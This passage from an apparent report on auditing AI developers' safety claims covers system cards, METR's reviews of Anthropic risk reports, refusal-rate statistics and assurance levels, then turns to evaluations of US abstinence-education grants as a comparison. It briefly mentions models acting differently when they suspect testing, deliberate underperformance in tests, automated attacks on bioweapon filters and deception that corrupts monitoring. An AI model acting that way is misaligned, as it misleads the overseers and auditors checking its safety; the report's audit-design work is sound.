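The index faces the same limits as the audits it might replace. It uses 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff gathered public documents, news reports and benchmark results, and surveyed the nine companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best. For safety frameworks, Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, followed by OpenAI with a C+ and Google DeepMind with a C. DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

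The experts judged the quality of a framework's contents as well as whether the required items were present. But they could not enter the companies, and the institute acknowledges that it "must assume official reports are truthful". It also could not assess how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose this. A developer whose staff ignore its excellent framework could therefore get a better grade for frameworks than a careful developer that publishes little.

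The index's area on current harms includes scores from safety benchmarks, which are evidence of how the models behave, though the institute describes these results as a floor and not a full picture of harm. Grades for the other areas are best read as expert opinion on what the companies have disclosed. A low grade for a missing framework is reliable, but when a company gets a high grade, someone still needs to check whether it does what it wrote.

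### Tests that do not support the conclusion

Outsiders can use a system card to check whether the published results support the developer's conclusion. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* recommends asking what the company claims, what it tested and whether the two match. Often they do not, because the company tests a narrow task and makes a broad claim.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined three system cards from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed at the time. The researchers compared the sections on chemical and biological tests with STREAM, a checklist of what outsiders need to know. They sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising their ratings.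 At least one card gave at least part of the required information for 16 of the 23 criteria, but no company stated concretely what result would have proved its conclusion wrong.

Without such a statement, a reader can't tell a safe score from a dangerous one. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google concluded that the model reached none of the danger thresholds in its framework. For chemistry and biology, Google compared the model's scores with those of earlier Gemini models, which showed that the new model was better but not whether it was dangerous. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison is uneven for one test because the experts took a harder version.

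Those scores do not show that Gemini could help someone make a weapon. A person who answers questions about viruses well can still fail in a laboratory, and so may someone following a model's advice. But the published scores alone could not support Google's conclusion. Stein-Perlman notes that Google also mentioned open-ended testing by people who tried to misuse the model, and justified its conclusion by saying that the model did not yet "consistently or completely" help with the most difficult stages. The evidence for that may be sound, but Google did not publish it.

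Google gave more context in other areas. For AI research, it reported that the model's average was below the human average, although its best attempts beat the best expert solutions on two tasks. For hacking, it said the model had not reached the threshold, but it disclosed a significant increase in ability and promised more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. Stein-Perlman thought the hacking scores were low enough to suggest that Google was right that the model was below the threshold, but objected that Google had not stated its thresholds.

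The other two companies had related problems. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. On three of the four biology tests it reported, o3 had matched or beaten experts. OpenAI did not explain why these results put the model just below its threshold rather than above it. Anthropic published thresholds for many of its tests, but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests its conclusion depended on. An auditor who checked only whether a threshold existed would have passed Anthropic, even where a reader could learn very little from the number.

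A developer can also run exactly the test it promised but choose a version too easy to reveal anything. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, which suggested no progress. The models had to pick one correct answer for each question. SecureBio, which developed the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version had perhaps reached the limit of what it could measure. OpenAI had disclosed which version it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 card came out, so this is not evidence of concealment.

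Results also depend on how hard the testers try. Developers call this elicitation, meaning the work of drawing out everything a model can do, for example by giving it suitable tools and several attempts. Stein-Perlman lists some large differences:

- Other researchers repeated hacking tests that Meta had run on one of its models, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%.
- Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability. After counting several attempts instead of one, it reported about 0.72.
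- Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 on a set of research tasks, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic cautioned that the two scores were not directly comparable.

Stein-Perlman describes these examples as cherry-picked, so they show how large the errors can be but not how common they are. A wrong score also doesn't always mean a wrong conclusion. Meta correctly concluded that its model didn't have dangerous hacking abilities, even though its tests were poor evidence for that. An auditor should still record such a case as a failure, because the same method could miss dangerous abilities in the next model.

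All these models are now out of date, and some practices have improved. The July 2026 index praised Anthropic for drawing out its models' abilities well in tests of independent AI research and of scheming against their users. It also credited OpenAI with a broader set of tests and strong outside testing. But the index still asked all three companies for clearer thresholds, so elicitation appears to have improved while the pass mark is still missing. A newer problem is that some models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, which can weaken even a well-run test.

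### Certificates without the work behind them

Some audits under Local Law 144 did so little to test the tool that their results were meaningless. The law allows an auditor to use test data when there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant result. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that had used a random-number function to make up applicants' scores. Random scores come out much the same for every group, so a biased tool would look as fair as an unbiased one. The auditor could calculate every ratio correctly and publish the results on time, and an official who checked for a published audit with the required figures would find nothing wrong.

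This was uncommon, since only 16% of the audit reports used test data of any kind, and not all of those used random numbers. Auditors more often gave a favourable verdict on thin evidence. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" various standards, including in audits that lacked data on the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

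They also found that reports for different employers contained many identical results. All of these reports came from DCI Consulting Group, and nearly all concerned the same vendor's tools. This may be innocent, because employers can legally share pooled data, but a reader could not tell from a report whether the results described the employer that had posted it. An auditor who finds identical results should ask for the underlying data, which would quickly show whether they do.

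A recent dispute concerns the kind of certificates that AI companies show to customers. In 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies comply with privacy and security rules, of falsely convincing hundreds of customers that they were compliant. The writer claimed to have worked at a former client of Delve. The American Bazaar reports that Delve called the post "misleading" and said it contained inaccurate claims. The exchange doesn't establish who is right, but either way, the practical response for a buyer is to ask for a sample of the evidence behind the certificate.

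A reader often can't judge an auditor's work from the published report. *Audit Cards* (2025) reviewed existing reports of AI evaluations and found that most left out the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access to the model. Without these facts, a reader can't distinguish a month of testing by independent specialists from an afternoon spent testing a public chatbot.

### Why process checks are still worth doing

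Even after so many failures, it would be a mistake to replace checks of documents and procedures with tests of models, because presence and conduct checks do some things well.

Presence checks are good at finding omissions. The July 2026 index reported that DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had no published safety framework, which anyone can discover without access to a model. Reed and colleagues' checklist was also a presence check. They used it to check whether each card compared the model with human experts, and found that Google had left that comparison out, which raised a real question about Google's conclusion. A presence check can be very useful if it covers the right items. ACF's 13 themes were a poor list for finding errors because they did not include accuracy.

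Process checks are also fairly cheap. Gomez and colleagues compare audits of a model, the systems around it and the company's decision-making. They rate audits of decision-making as the cheapest and least disruptive, and expect their findings to stay valid longest. Tests of a model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists and go out of date as people find new ways round the safeguards. These ratings are the researchers' judgement, not measurements, and may be too optimistic about how long the findings stay valid, since four leading developers recently rewrote their pledges.

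Third, process checks leave records for later tests. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding and extracting the New York audits, partly because employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. In 86% of the audits, they could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, though the law requires it. Without dates and version numbers, they could not tell whether a change in results from 2023 to 2024 came from the tool or from the data. A check that every file has a date and a version number would have made a much more interesting study possible.

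Finally, regulators may have nothing better to check. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer (2003) considered what they called management-based regulation, which makes companies plan for their own risks without prescribing equipment or limiting the harm they cause. They argued that such rules suit industries where companies differ too much to follow one set of instructions and where regulators can't easily measure results. Both conditions apply to the worst risks from AI, because developers change their methods constantly and a regulator can't judge them by the number of catastrophes when there have been none.

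Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors tend to examine an organisation's systems of control instead of its work, and his criticism applies to these cases. Industries whose results are hard to measure have the best reason to rely on process checks. But in those industries nobody will notice when the paperwork stops matching the work, so hollow checks can last longest there.

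Coglianese and Lazer's argument and Power's are compatible, because results that are hard to measure in full can often be measured in part. Nobody can count the pandemics that a developer's safeguards have prevented, but a tester can check whether the safeguards block a request for help with a pathogen. An auditor can look for a test like this that each item in a process check could fail, and run a few of those tests. The *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* proposal allows this, since a company can let its reviewer go beyond documents. Where no test is possible, the auditor should state in the conclusion that the company followed its procedure and that nobody knows whether the procedure works.

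## Test whether a developer's safety claims are accurate

A developer may make hundreds of safety claims about its models, and an auditor has time to test only some of them. The steps below focus on the claims that would do the most damage if false.

1. List the claims that the safety conclusion depends on.
2. Rank them by what would follow if each were false.
3. Trace the important ones to raw records.
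4. Rerun a sample of the developer's tests.
5. Test independently with fresh material.
6. Judge whether the tests could have found the problem.
7. Report what nobody could check.

METR has done much of this work on Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues for a conclusion about how dangerous its models are. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from spring 2026, examines the argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The worry is that a model that can do researchers' work could speed up the development of weapons or more dangerous AI.

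### List and rank the claims

An auditor can ask the developer which claims its conclusion depends on, or work them out from its documents. Asking is quicker, and it avoids later arguments about whether the auditor misread the documents. But a developer is unlikely to list an assumption it has not noticed. Anthropic had not marked any claims as central, so METR picked out five and graded them on the reasoning, how clearly Anthropic had presented the evidence, and whether METR agreed.

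METR found two gaps in Anthropic's argument by asking what its conclusion required. First, Anthropic had looked mainly at AI research and treated it as an early warning for other fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. Second, Anthropic had ruled out only the full automation of AI research, but AI could still advance dangerously fast if a model ran all the experiments while people chose the direction of research.

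Some important claims are missing from the documents because they seem too obvious to write down. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had sections on real-time filters, monitoring and access controls against chemical and biological weapons. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters had not been running on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging.

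Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, and staff read 62 flagged ones that neither its own teams nor deliberate safety testing could explain. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic still raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low". An auditor who had listed the claim "the filters cover everyone who can use the model" would have had a reason to ask about contractors.

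The auditor ranks the claims by supposing that each one is false and asking whether the safety conclusion would still hold. METR sorts the problems it finds in a similar way. It calls a problem critical if it would probably change the report's main conclusion, and significant if it creates real doubt about a claim without changing that conclusion.

An auditor could instead begin with the claims that are easiest to check. This keeps the audit cheap, but Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can easily end up examining whatever is most legible instead of what matters most for risk. An auditor could also begin with the claims most likely to be wrong, which is a good way to choose between equally important claims.

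According to Anthropic's report, Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the tests of independent work that the tests could no longer rule out dangerous ability. On both counts, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

### Trace the claims to their records

For a minor claim, a written answer from the developer may be enough. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. But these answers are the developer's own attestations, so for a claim near the top of the list, the auditor should ask for the test questions, the model's full answers, the scores and any results the developer left out.

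METR had some of the information it needed to check Anthropic's survey. It received the survey questions, details of how Anthropic had followed up with participants, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring the pace of research. It also had material from an earlier review of a related report: five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and replies to more than two dozen questions.

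The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met this threshold. It disclosed in the system card that five had first answered differently and that it had then contacted them. Anthropic said they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR learned from correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

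The mistake was too small to change the conclusion, but a reader could not have found it in the published report. METR also objected that Anthropic had contacted only the employees whose answers implied more risk, which could bias the result. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressured anyone strongly, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. A stricter auditor would have asked for the messages themselves, with the names removed.

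METR (2026) published two versions of its review. One covers the report as Anthropic wrote it. The other assumes that Anthropic would disclose the missing answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the improved tools. Publishing both is good practice, because if METR had published only the second, readers would not have known there was an error to correct.

### Rerun some tests and write new ones

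Genuine records can still contain results that nobody else could reproduce, so the auditor repeats some of the developer's tests with the same questions, settings and model version. If the score differs, the cause may be the scoring, the number of attempts or chance, and the auditor can investigate each.

Rerunning every test would be slow and expensive. If the auditor reruns only the most important tests, any mistake found will matter, but the auditor will learn little about the rest. A random sample supports a conclusion about the whole set but may miss the most important test. The best compromise is to rerun all of the most important tests and a random sample of the others.

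The sample has to be larger than many people expect. Suppose an auditor checks 59 randomly chosen statements from a developer's safety documents and finds no errors. If 5% of all the statements were false, the chance of drawing 59 true ones would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% are false. In a set of 1,000 statements, nearly 50 could still be false. If the auditor checked only 20 statements and 5% of the full set were false, the chance of finding no errors would be 36%.

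Repeating the developer's test also repeats its weaknesses. The developer may have adjusted its filter until it blocked the test's questions, or the questions may have been in the model's training data, which can happen by accident. The Next Web reports that some of Anthropic's evaluations leaked into its training data, and that a mechanism for keeping data out had failed repeatedly.

Fresh questions avoid this problem if the developer does not see them in advance. The auditor can write them, commission specialists to write them, or use a private set that another organisation maintains. Questions written for the audit are the hardest for the developer to prepare for, but they take time to write and may vary in quality. A private set that testers have used before allows comparison with earlier models, though it becomes less private each time someone runs it on a developer's computers. Brundage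 and colleagues recommend test environments in which the developer can neither watch nor influence the tests.

### A claimed refusal rate of 99%

Suppose a developer claims that its safeguard refuses at least 99% of requests in a prohibited category, such as help with making a biological weapon. An auditor sends 300 new requests, and the model answers 12 of them. The four kinds of check would produce very different reports on this safeguard.

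| Check | What the auditor could report |
|---|---|
| Presence | The system card gives a refusal rate for the category. |
| Conduct | The developer ran its refusal test on this model before release, as its framework requires. |
| Accuracy | The model refused 288 of 300 fresh requests, or 96%. The claim of at least 99% fails. |
| Outcome | Nobody has measured whether fewer people obtained dangerous help than would have done without the safeguard. |

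To reach the verdict on accuracy, the auditor has to rule out bad luck. A safeguard that refuses exactly 99% would let through three requests in 300 on average, but sometimes more. A 95% interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate, using a method that captures it in 95% of random samples. The simplest version is:

0.96 ± 1.96 × √(0.96 × 0.04 ÷ 300) = 0.96 ± 0.022

That gives a refusal rate between 93.8% and 98.2%. This formula is rough when failures are rare. The Wilson interval works better near 0% and 100%, and it gives a range of 93.1% to 97.7%. Both ranges are entirely below 99%. If the safeguard refused 99% of requests, a random sample of 300 would produce 12 or more failures only about once in 16,000 tests.

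A claim that a model refuses at least 99% of harmful requests takes more evidence to support than many developers may expect. If the true rate were just 99%, the chance of *n* refusals in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 299. The auditor therefore needs 299 requests without a failure to support the claim with 95% confidence.

That test is hard to pass. A safeguard that refuses 99.5% of requests fails half as often as the developer's claim allows, but it would still let at least one request through in about 78% of such tests. An auditor willing to accept one failure would need 473 requests. The auditor should choose the number of requests beforehand, because a developer that can keep adding requests until the result looks good will pass too easily.

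In a test of 300 requests, between one and six failures would neither support nor refute the claim. The auditor should report such a test as inconclusive, even though the developer will probably want to describe six failures as a refusal rate of 98% and "close to target".

These figures assume that the auditor drew the requests at random from the ones the claim covers, and that the results are independent. If the auditor writes ten requests and rewords each one 30 times, the 300 results provide much less information than they would if every request were based on a different idea.

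The developer may also reply that its 99% figure referred to ordinary requests, whereas the auditor disguised some requests as fiction or chemistry homework. Before testing, the developer and auditor should agree on what counts as a request in the category and whether a partial answer counts as a refusal. Requests sampled from real users best show how the safeguard performs in ordinary use, while requests from specialists trying to defeat it better show how it would perform against a serious attacker.

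The sample must also include requests sent through every route to the model. If an auditor had sent 3,000 requests to Anthropic's public service in early 2026, the results would not have covered the contractors' platforms, where the filters were off.

Even if a developer's claim about a safeguard is accurate, the safeguard may offer less protection than it seems to. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who sends 299 requests has a 95% chance of getting at least one answer. A safeguard that refuses 99% of requests may stop a curious teenager but not a patient terrorist, unless the developer also notices and blocks people who keep trying.

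### Judge whether the test could have found the problem

A developer can easily pass by using a weak test, so a favourable result is informative only if a dangerous model would have produced a different one. Anthropic's staff survey was poor evidence because the lowest probability participants could choose was "<50% chance". Even if all 16 had chosen it immediately, each could have thought there was a 49% chance that Opus 4.6 would soon be able to replace a researcher, so Anthropic could not infer "very low" risk from those answers.

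METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage. It also criticised the framing, because the survey asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" and stated that Anthropic would use the answers to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level. METR concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate, but agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. An auditor can reject an argument and accept its conclusion, provided the auditor's report keeps the two judgements separate, as METR's did.

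Tests can also be too easy to reveal a model's limits. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model completed some that no public model METR had evaluated could do, and METR could not use the tasks to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged from wider evidence that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but did not present the 38 tasks as proof of this.

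An auditor can check a refusal test by running it on a version of the model with the safeguard switched off. If that version also refuses nearly everything, the requests are probably too mild to test the safeguard, or the scorers are counting evasive but useful answers as refusals. Similarly, the auditor can plant a few errors in a set of records to see whether the people tracing claims find them. These checks take extra work, but without them a clean result may only mean that the audit couldn't have detected a problem.

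### Report what nobody could check

An auditor's report should state the time spent, the versions tested, the source of each important piece of evidence and anything the developer refused to provide, so that readers can judge how much weight to give it. In its summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) disclosed that it had relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had used the model for ten business days to run a few tests of its own. It also disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the text.

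When some of the evidence is secret, the auditor has to choose how much to tell the public. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), one of METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.

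METR had much more to examine for the section on automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the results, reports that METR received test scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with researchers between 12 August and 29 October. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves.

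This access let METR compare the public report with the private one. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but left out uncertainty that readers would want to know about.

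METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An auditor who only asked whether the risk was low would have missed this disagreement.

Readers can't check much of this for themselves. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where they are relying on its judgement. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board or a regulator and publishing a shorter one. Someone outside the audit team could then examine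 the secret evidence, although the public would still have to trust whoever reads it.

### The access each step needs

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them, gather more evidence themselves, and examine more of the company.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can find | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
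| AAL-1, limited assurance | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of a model and a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | At least several months; partial access to a model's internal workings, samples of test logs, decision records and staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
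| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years; full access to all models, constant monitoring and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous; checks of the hardware, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

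Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a general minimum for the most capable AI systems and want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. Writing in January 2026, they thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They put AAL-3 at early 2027 and AAL-4 at late 2027 at the earliest, assuming large investments that might not happen.

Matching the seven steps to these levels is approximate, but it gives someone commissioning an audit an idea of what to ask for.

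| Step | Access needed | Lowest suitable level |
|---|---|---|
| List and rank the claims | Public documents, and preferably the unredacted risk report | AAL-1 |
| Trace claims to records | Test logs, decision records and staff | AAL-2 |
| Rerun the developer's tests | The original questions, settings and model version | AAL-2 |
| Test with fresh material | Use of the model and its safeguards as customers get them | AAL-1 |
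| Judge whether the tests could find the problem | Versions without safeguards; some access to the model's internal workings | AAL-1 for a simple check, AAL-2 for a thorough one |
| Report what nobody could check | A contractual right to disclose gaps and redactions | Any |

An auditor at AAL-1 could therefore refute the 99% refusal claim but might not be able to explain the error. The developer may have used easier questions, scored them generously, tested a different version of the model or left out bad results. The auditor needs the records that come with AAL-2 to tell which of these happened. At that level, auditors also check that the model they tested is the one customers use, and look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming in tests.

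AAL-2 still rests on the assumptions that the sampled areas are typical of the company and that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. An AAL-2 conclusion therefore does not prove that a developer has no hidden model.

METR's autumn work at Anthropic resembled AAL-2 in its length, interviews and use of internal data, but METR did not run the unreleased models. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". If that includes running internal models, METR could repeat Anthropic's tests as well as read their results.

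### Cost, secrecy and speed

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. An AAL-2 audit might cost $1 million or more, and the two higher levels might cost several million dollars a year. The largest developers can easily afford that, but it would be a serious expense for a small one. Each audit also takes time from the developer's own safety staff.

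Some of the work is much cheaper. Anyone with ordinary access to a model can send it 300 new requests, provided the developer's terms allow this and specialists can judge the answers safely. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR did without the companies' involvement. A buyer with a small budget might get more from an independent test of one important claim than from a light review of everything.

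Security is a more serious objection, because an auditor that holds secret information becomes a target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026 and used up credits on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

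Auditors can reduce the risk of leaks by holding less confidential information. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss under a codename. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors read the most sensitive documents only at the company's offices, or run tests in secure environments that prevent information from leaving. Developers already accept comparable risks when they benefit. Anthropic let about 50,000 contractors use its models. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, but many of these vendors could not have screened out even a fairly unskilled attacker. Auditors would read internal records, which the contractors could not, but an audit team would be far smaller.

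Developers also object that audits would expose trade secrets. Anthropic said its redactions from METR's assessment removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, which is a safety concern as well as a commercial one. This justifies limiting what the auditor publishes, but not what the auditor sees. The auditor should also judge whether each redaction is necessary, which METR did not do for the evidence missing from the February report. Anthropic had one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, review a draft of the August report. The Next Web reports that the model objected to the complete removal of one incident and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version.

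The last objection is that models change too quickly for careful audits. METR began its official review of the February report on 6 March and published the review on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

Automation can shorten parts of the work. Anthropic compared an automated system for attacking its biological weapons filters with bug bounty participants, who earn rewards for finding weaknesses. Across 24 combinations of question and filter, the system beat the best human attempt in 23 and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months. Mythos 5 reviewed the August draft in 24 minutes, during which it could search internal messages, documents and code. The review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports", and Anthropic accepted the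 criticism as fair.

An outside auditor could use AI models to search a company's records and spend the time saved on checking the highest-priority claims. People would still need to confirm what the models find, and a company's own model is not an independent reviewer.

The auditor can also examine the developer's decision-making and security between releases, since these change more slowly than models do, and keep the period before a release for fresh tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and automatically withdraw the finding when an assumption no longer holds. An auditor reporting on the refusal test, for example, could specify that the conclusion lapses as soon as the developer changes the filter or the model behind it.

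## Measure whether the safety programme works

HHS needed separate evidence on accuracy and effectiveness, because an accurate curriculum can fail to change what teenagers do, and one with errors might still persuade some of them to wait. AI auditors also need both kinds of evidence. A developer may correctly report that its filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, while the people who made those requests get their answers from another company's model.

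### How the grants' measures moved away from behaviour

GAO recorded what HHS required Community-Based grantees to report each year.

| Fiscal year of grant | What grantees had to report |
|---|---|
| 2001 | How many participants completed the programme, had had sex, and had cut down on risks such as smoking and drugs; the birth rate among girls who took part |
| 2002–2004 | How many completed the programme, understood two of its main messages, said they could resist sexual advances, committed to abstain until marriage, and intended to avoid risky situations |
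| 2005 | No specific measures |
| 2006 | Goals that each grantee chose with an outside evaluator; outputs such as the number of young people served |

After 2001, grantees no longer had to report whether participants had had sex or given birth. HHS officials told GAO that they changed the measures partly because people in abstinence education thought the original ones did not accurately reflect grantees' efforts.

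That complaint had some merit. Few 12-year-olds would have a baby during a one-year course even if the course were bad, and a raw birth rate makes grantees that work with high-risk girls look worse. But HHS could have dealt with this by adding a comparison group. Instead, it measured whether pupils had absorbed the lessons, even though a teenager can sincerely promise to abstain and later have sex.

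The 2006 rules improved on this by requiring grantees to spend at least 15% of their budgets on outside evaluators. HHS said this could come to $450,000 per grant over five years. But ACF did not require the evaluators to use a comparison group, and grantees could measure knowledge or declared intentions. They could also report outputs such as the number of marketing leaflets they had handed out.

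ACF judged its two programmes as a whole by the national teenage birth rate and the share of high school pupils who had had sex. GAO objected that these figures combined teenagers who had attended a programme with those who had not. Teenage births had also been falling since the early 1990s, years before the first State Program grant, so a further fall was weak evidence that the grants worked.

OPA set stricter rules for its smaller programme, requiring evaluators to use comparison groups where possible and follow participants for at least six months. But many communities would not let grantees ask about sexual behaviour, and one official told GAO that this kept OPA from measuring it.

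### The trial of four State Program projects

In 1997, Congress authorised a scientific evaluation of the State Program. The research firm Mathematica Policy Research carried it out, and HHS released the results in April 2007 in *Impacts of Four Title V, Section 510 Abstinence Education Programs*.

The researchers visited 28 programmes and chose four that could support a randomised trial, in Powhatan, Virginia; Miami; Milwaukee; and Clarksdale, Mississippi. From 1999 to 2001 they collected lists of eligible pupils whose parents had consented, and used a random number generator to order each list. If a project had 200 applicants and 100 places, the first 100 pupils on the list got places and the rest became the control group, who received whatever health and sex education their schools normally offered. Because places were assigned at random, the researchers could attribute any later difference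 between the groups to the programme if it was too large to be luck.

In 2005 and early 2006, four to six years after the pupils had joined, the researchers surveyed 2,057 of the original 2,501. Their average age was about 16 and a half.

| Result | Programme group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Had never had sex | 49% | 49% |
| Average age at first sex, among those who had had it | 14.9 | 14.9 |
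| Had sex in the past year without always using a condom | 21% | 21% |
| Had been pregnant or made someone pregnant | 10% | 10% |
| Believed condoms never prevent HIV | 21% | 17% |
| Believed condoms never prevent herpes or human papillomavirus | 23% | 15% |

Only the differences in the last two rows are statistically significant. The programmes had no detectable effect on abstinence. They also did not increase unprotected sex, which some critics had feared they would.

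But the programmes left more teenagers believing, wrongly, that condoms never prevent HIV. Much of this effect came from Powhatan, which used three curricula. One was WAIT Training, which its publisher later revised after the congressional review, but the trial cannot show which curriculum was responsible. Powhatan's project also made pupils better at telling sexually transmitted diseases from other diseases. They gave correct answers 83% of the time, compared with 75% in the control group. The researchers could not detect an effect on behaviour from either the false belief or the improved knowledge.

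The trial also tested some of the measures that HHS had adopted for the Community-Based Program in 2002. In the first year, Mathematica asked pupils whether they had pledged to abstain and, at the two sites with older pupils, how well they could refuse sex. Neither answer predicted who would still be abstinent three to five years later, so a grantee could have reported excellent figures on both without changing teenagers' behaviour.

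Pupils' support for abstinence predicted their later behaviour. Each extra point of support, on a scale from 0 to 3, was associated with an 8-percentage-point increase in the share who remained abstinent. After the first year, the programme group averaged 1.89 and the control group 1.80, a statistically significant gain of 0.09. Even if the attitude caused the behaviour and the gain lasted, it would have raised abstinence by only about 0.7 percentage points (0.09 × 8). By the final survey, the gain had shrunk to 0.02, with averages of 1.62 and 1.60.

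### What the trial could not settle

The trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4 percentage points in abstinence but, on the same assumptions, only about a one-in-three chance of detecting one of 2 points. It is good evidence against a large average effect in these four projects, but it could have missed a small one.

The evidence was much weaker for each project alone. In Miami, 48% of the programme group had abstained for the past year, compared with 43% of the control group, and that difference could easily have been due to chance. One reason is that many of the girls who won places never took part: 35% in Miami and up to 43% in Milwaukee. The researchers still counted them in the programme group, because pupils who turn up may differ from those who don't. They then estimated the effect on participants by dividing the difference by the share who took part, which turns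 Miami's 5 points into about 8. The uncertainty grows in the same proportion, so the larger number is no stronger as evidence.

Supporters of abstinence education had several objections. HHS's *Report Released on Four Title V Abstinence Education Programs* (2007) pointed out that these were four of more than 700 programmes, were among the first to receive money, and taught only younger pupils. According to Education Week (2007), Robert Rector of the Heritage Foundation, who had helped create the State Program, said the programmes were old and their pupils had received little or no follow-up support. Valerie Huber, who ran the National Abstinence Education Association, said programmes had since improved by reinforcing their message consistently.

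These are good reasons not to apply the result to a course for 17-year-olds, but they are not evidence that the newer courses worked. Anyone whose programme keeps changing can make the same objection to every long trial.

In *Abstinence Education: Assessing the Evidence*, Kim and Rector (2008) added that some pupils answered the last survey as long as five years after their lessons ended. They also listed 21 studies of abstinence programmes and virginity pledges, 16 of which had reported positive results. In one, 9.2% of pupils on a Virginia course began having sex within a year, compared with 16.4% at nearby schools without the course. But most of these researchers had not assigned pupils at random, so they could adjust only for the differences they had measured. A small randomised study in Philadelphia found less sexual activity three months after an abstinence course but generally no difference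 at six or 12 months, so some programmes may have had real effects that faded.

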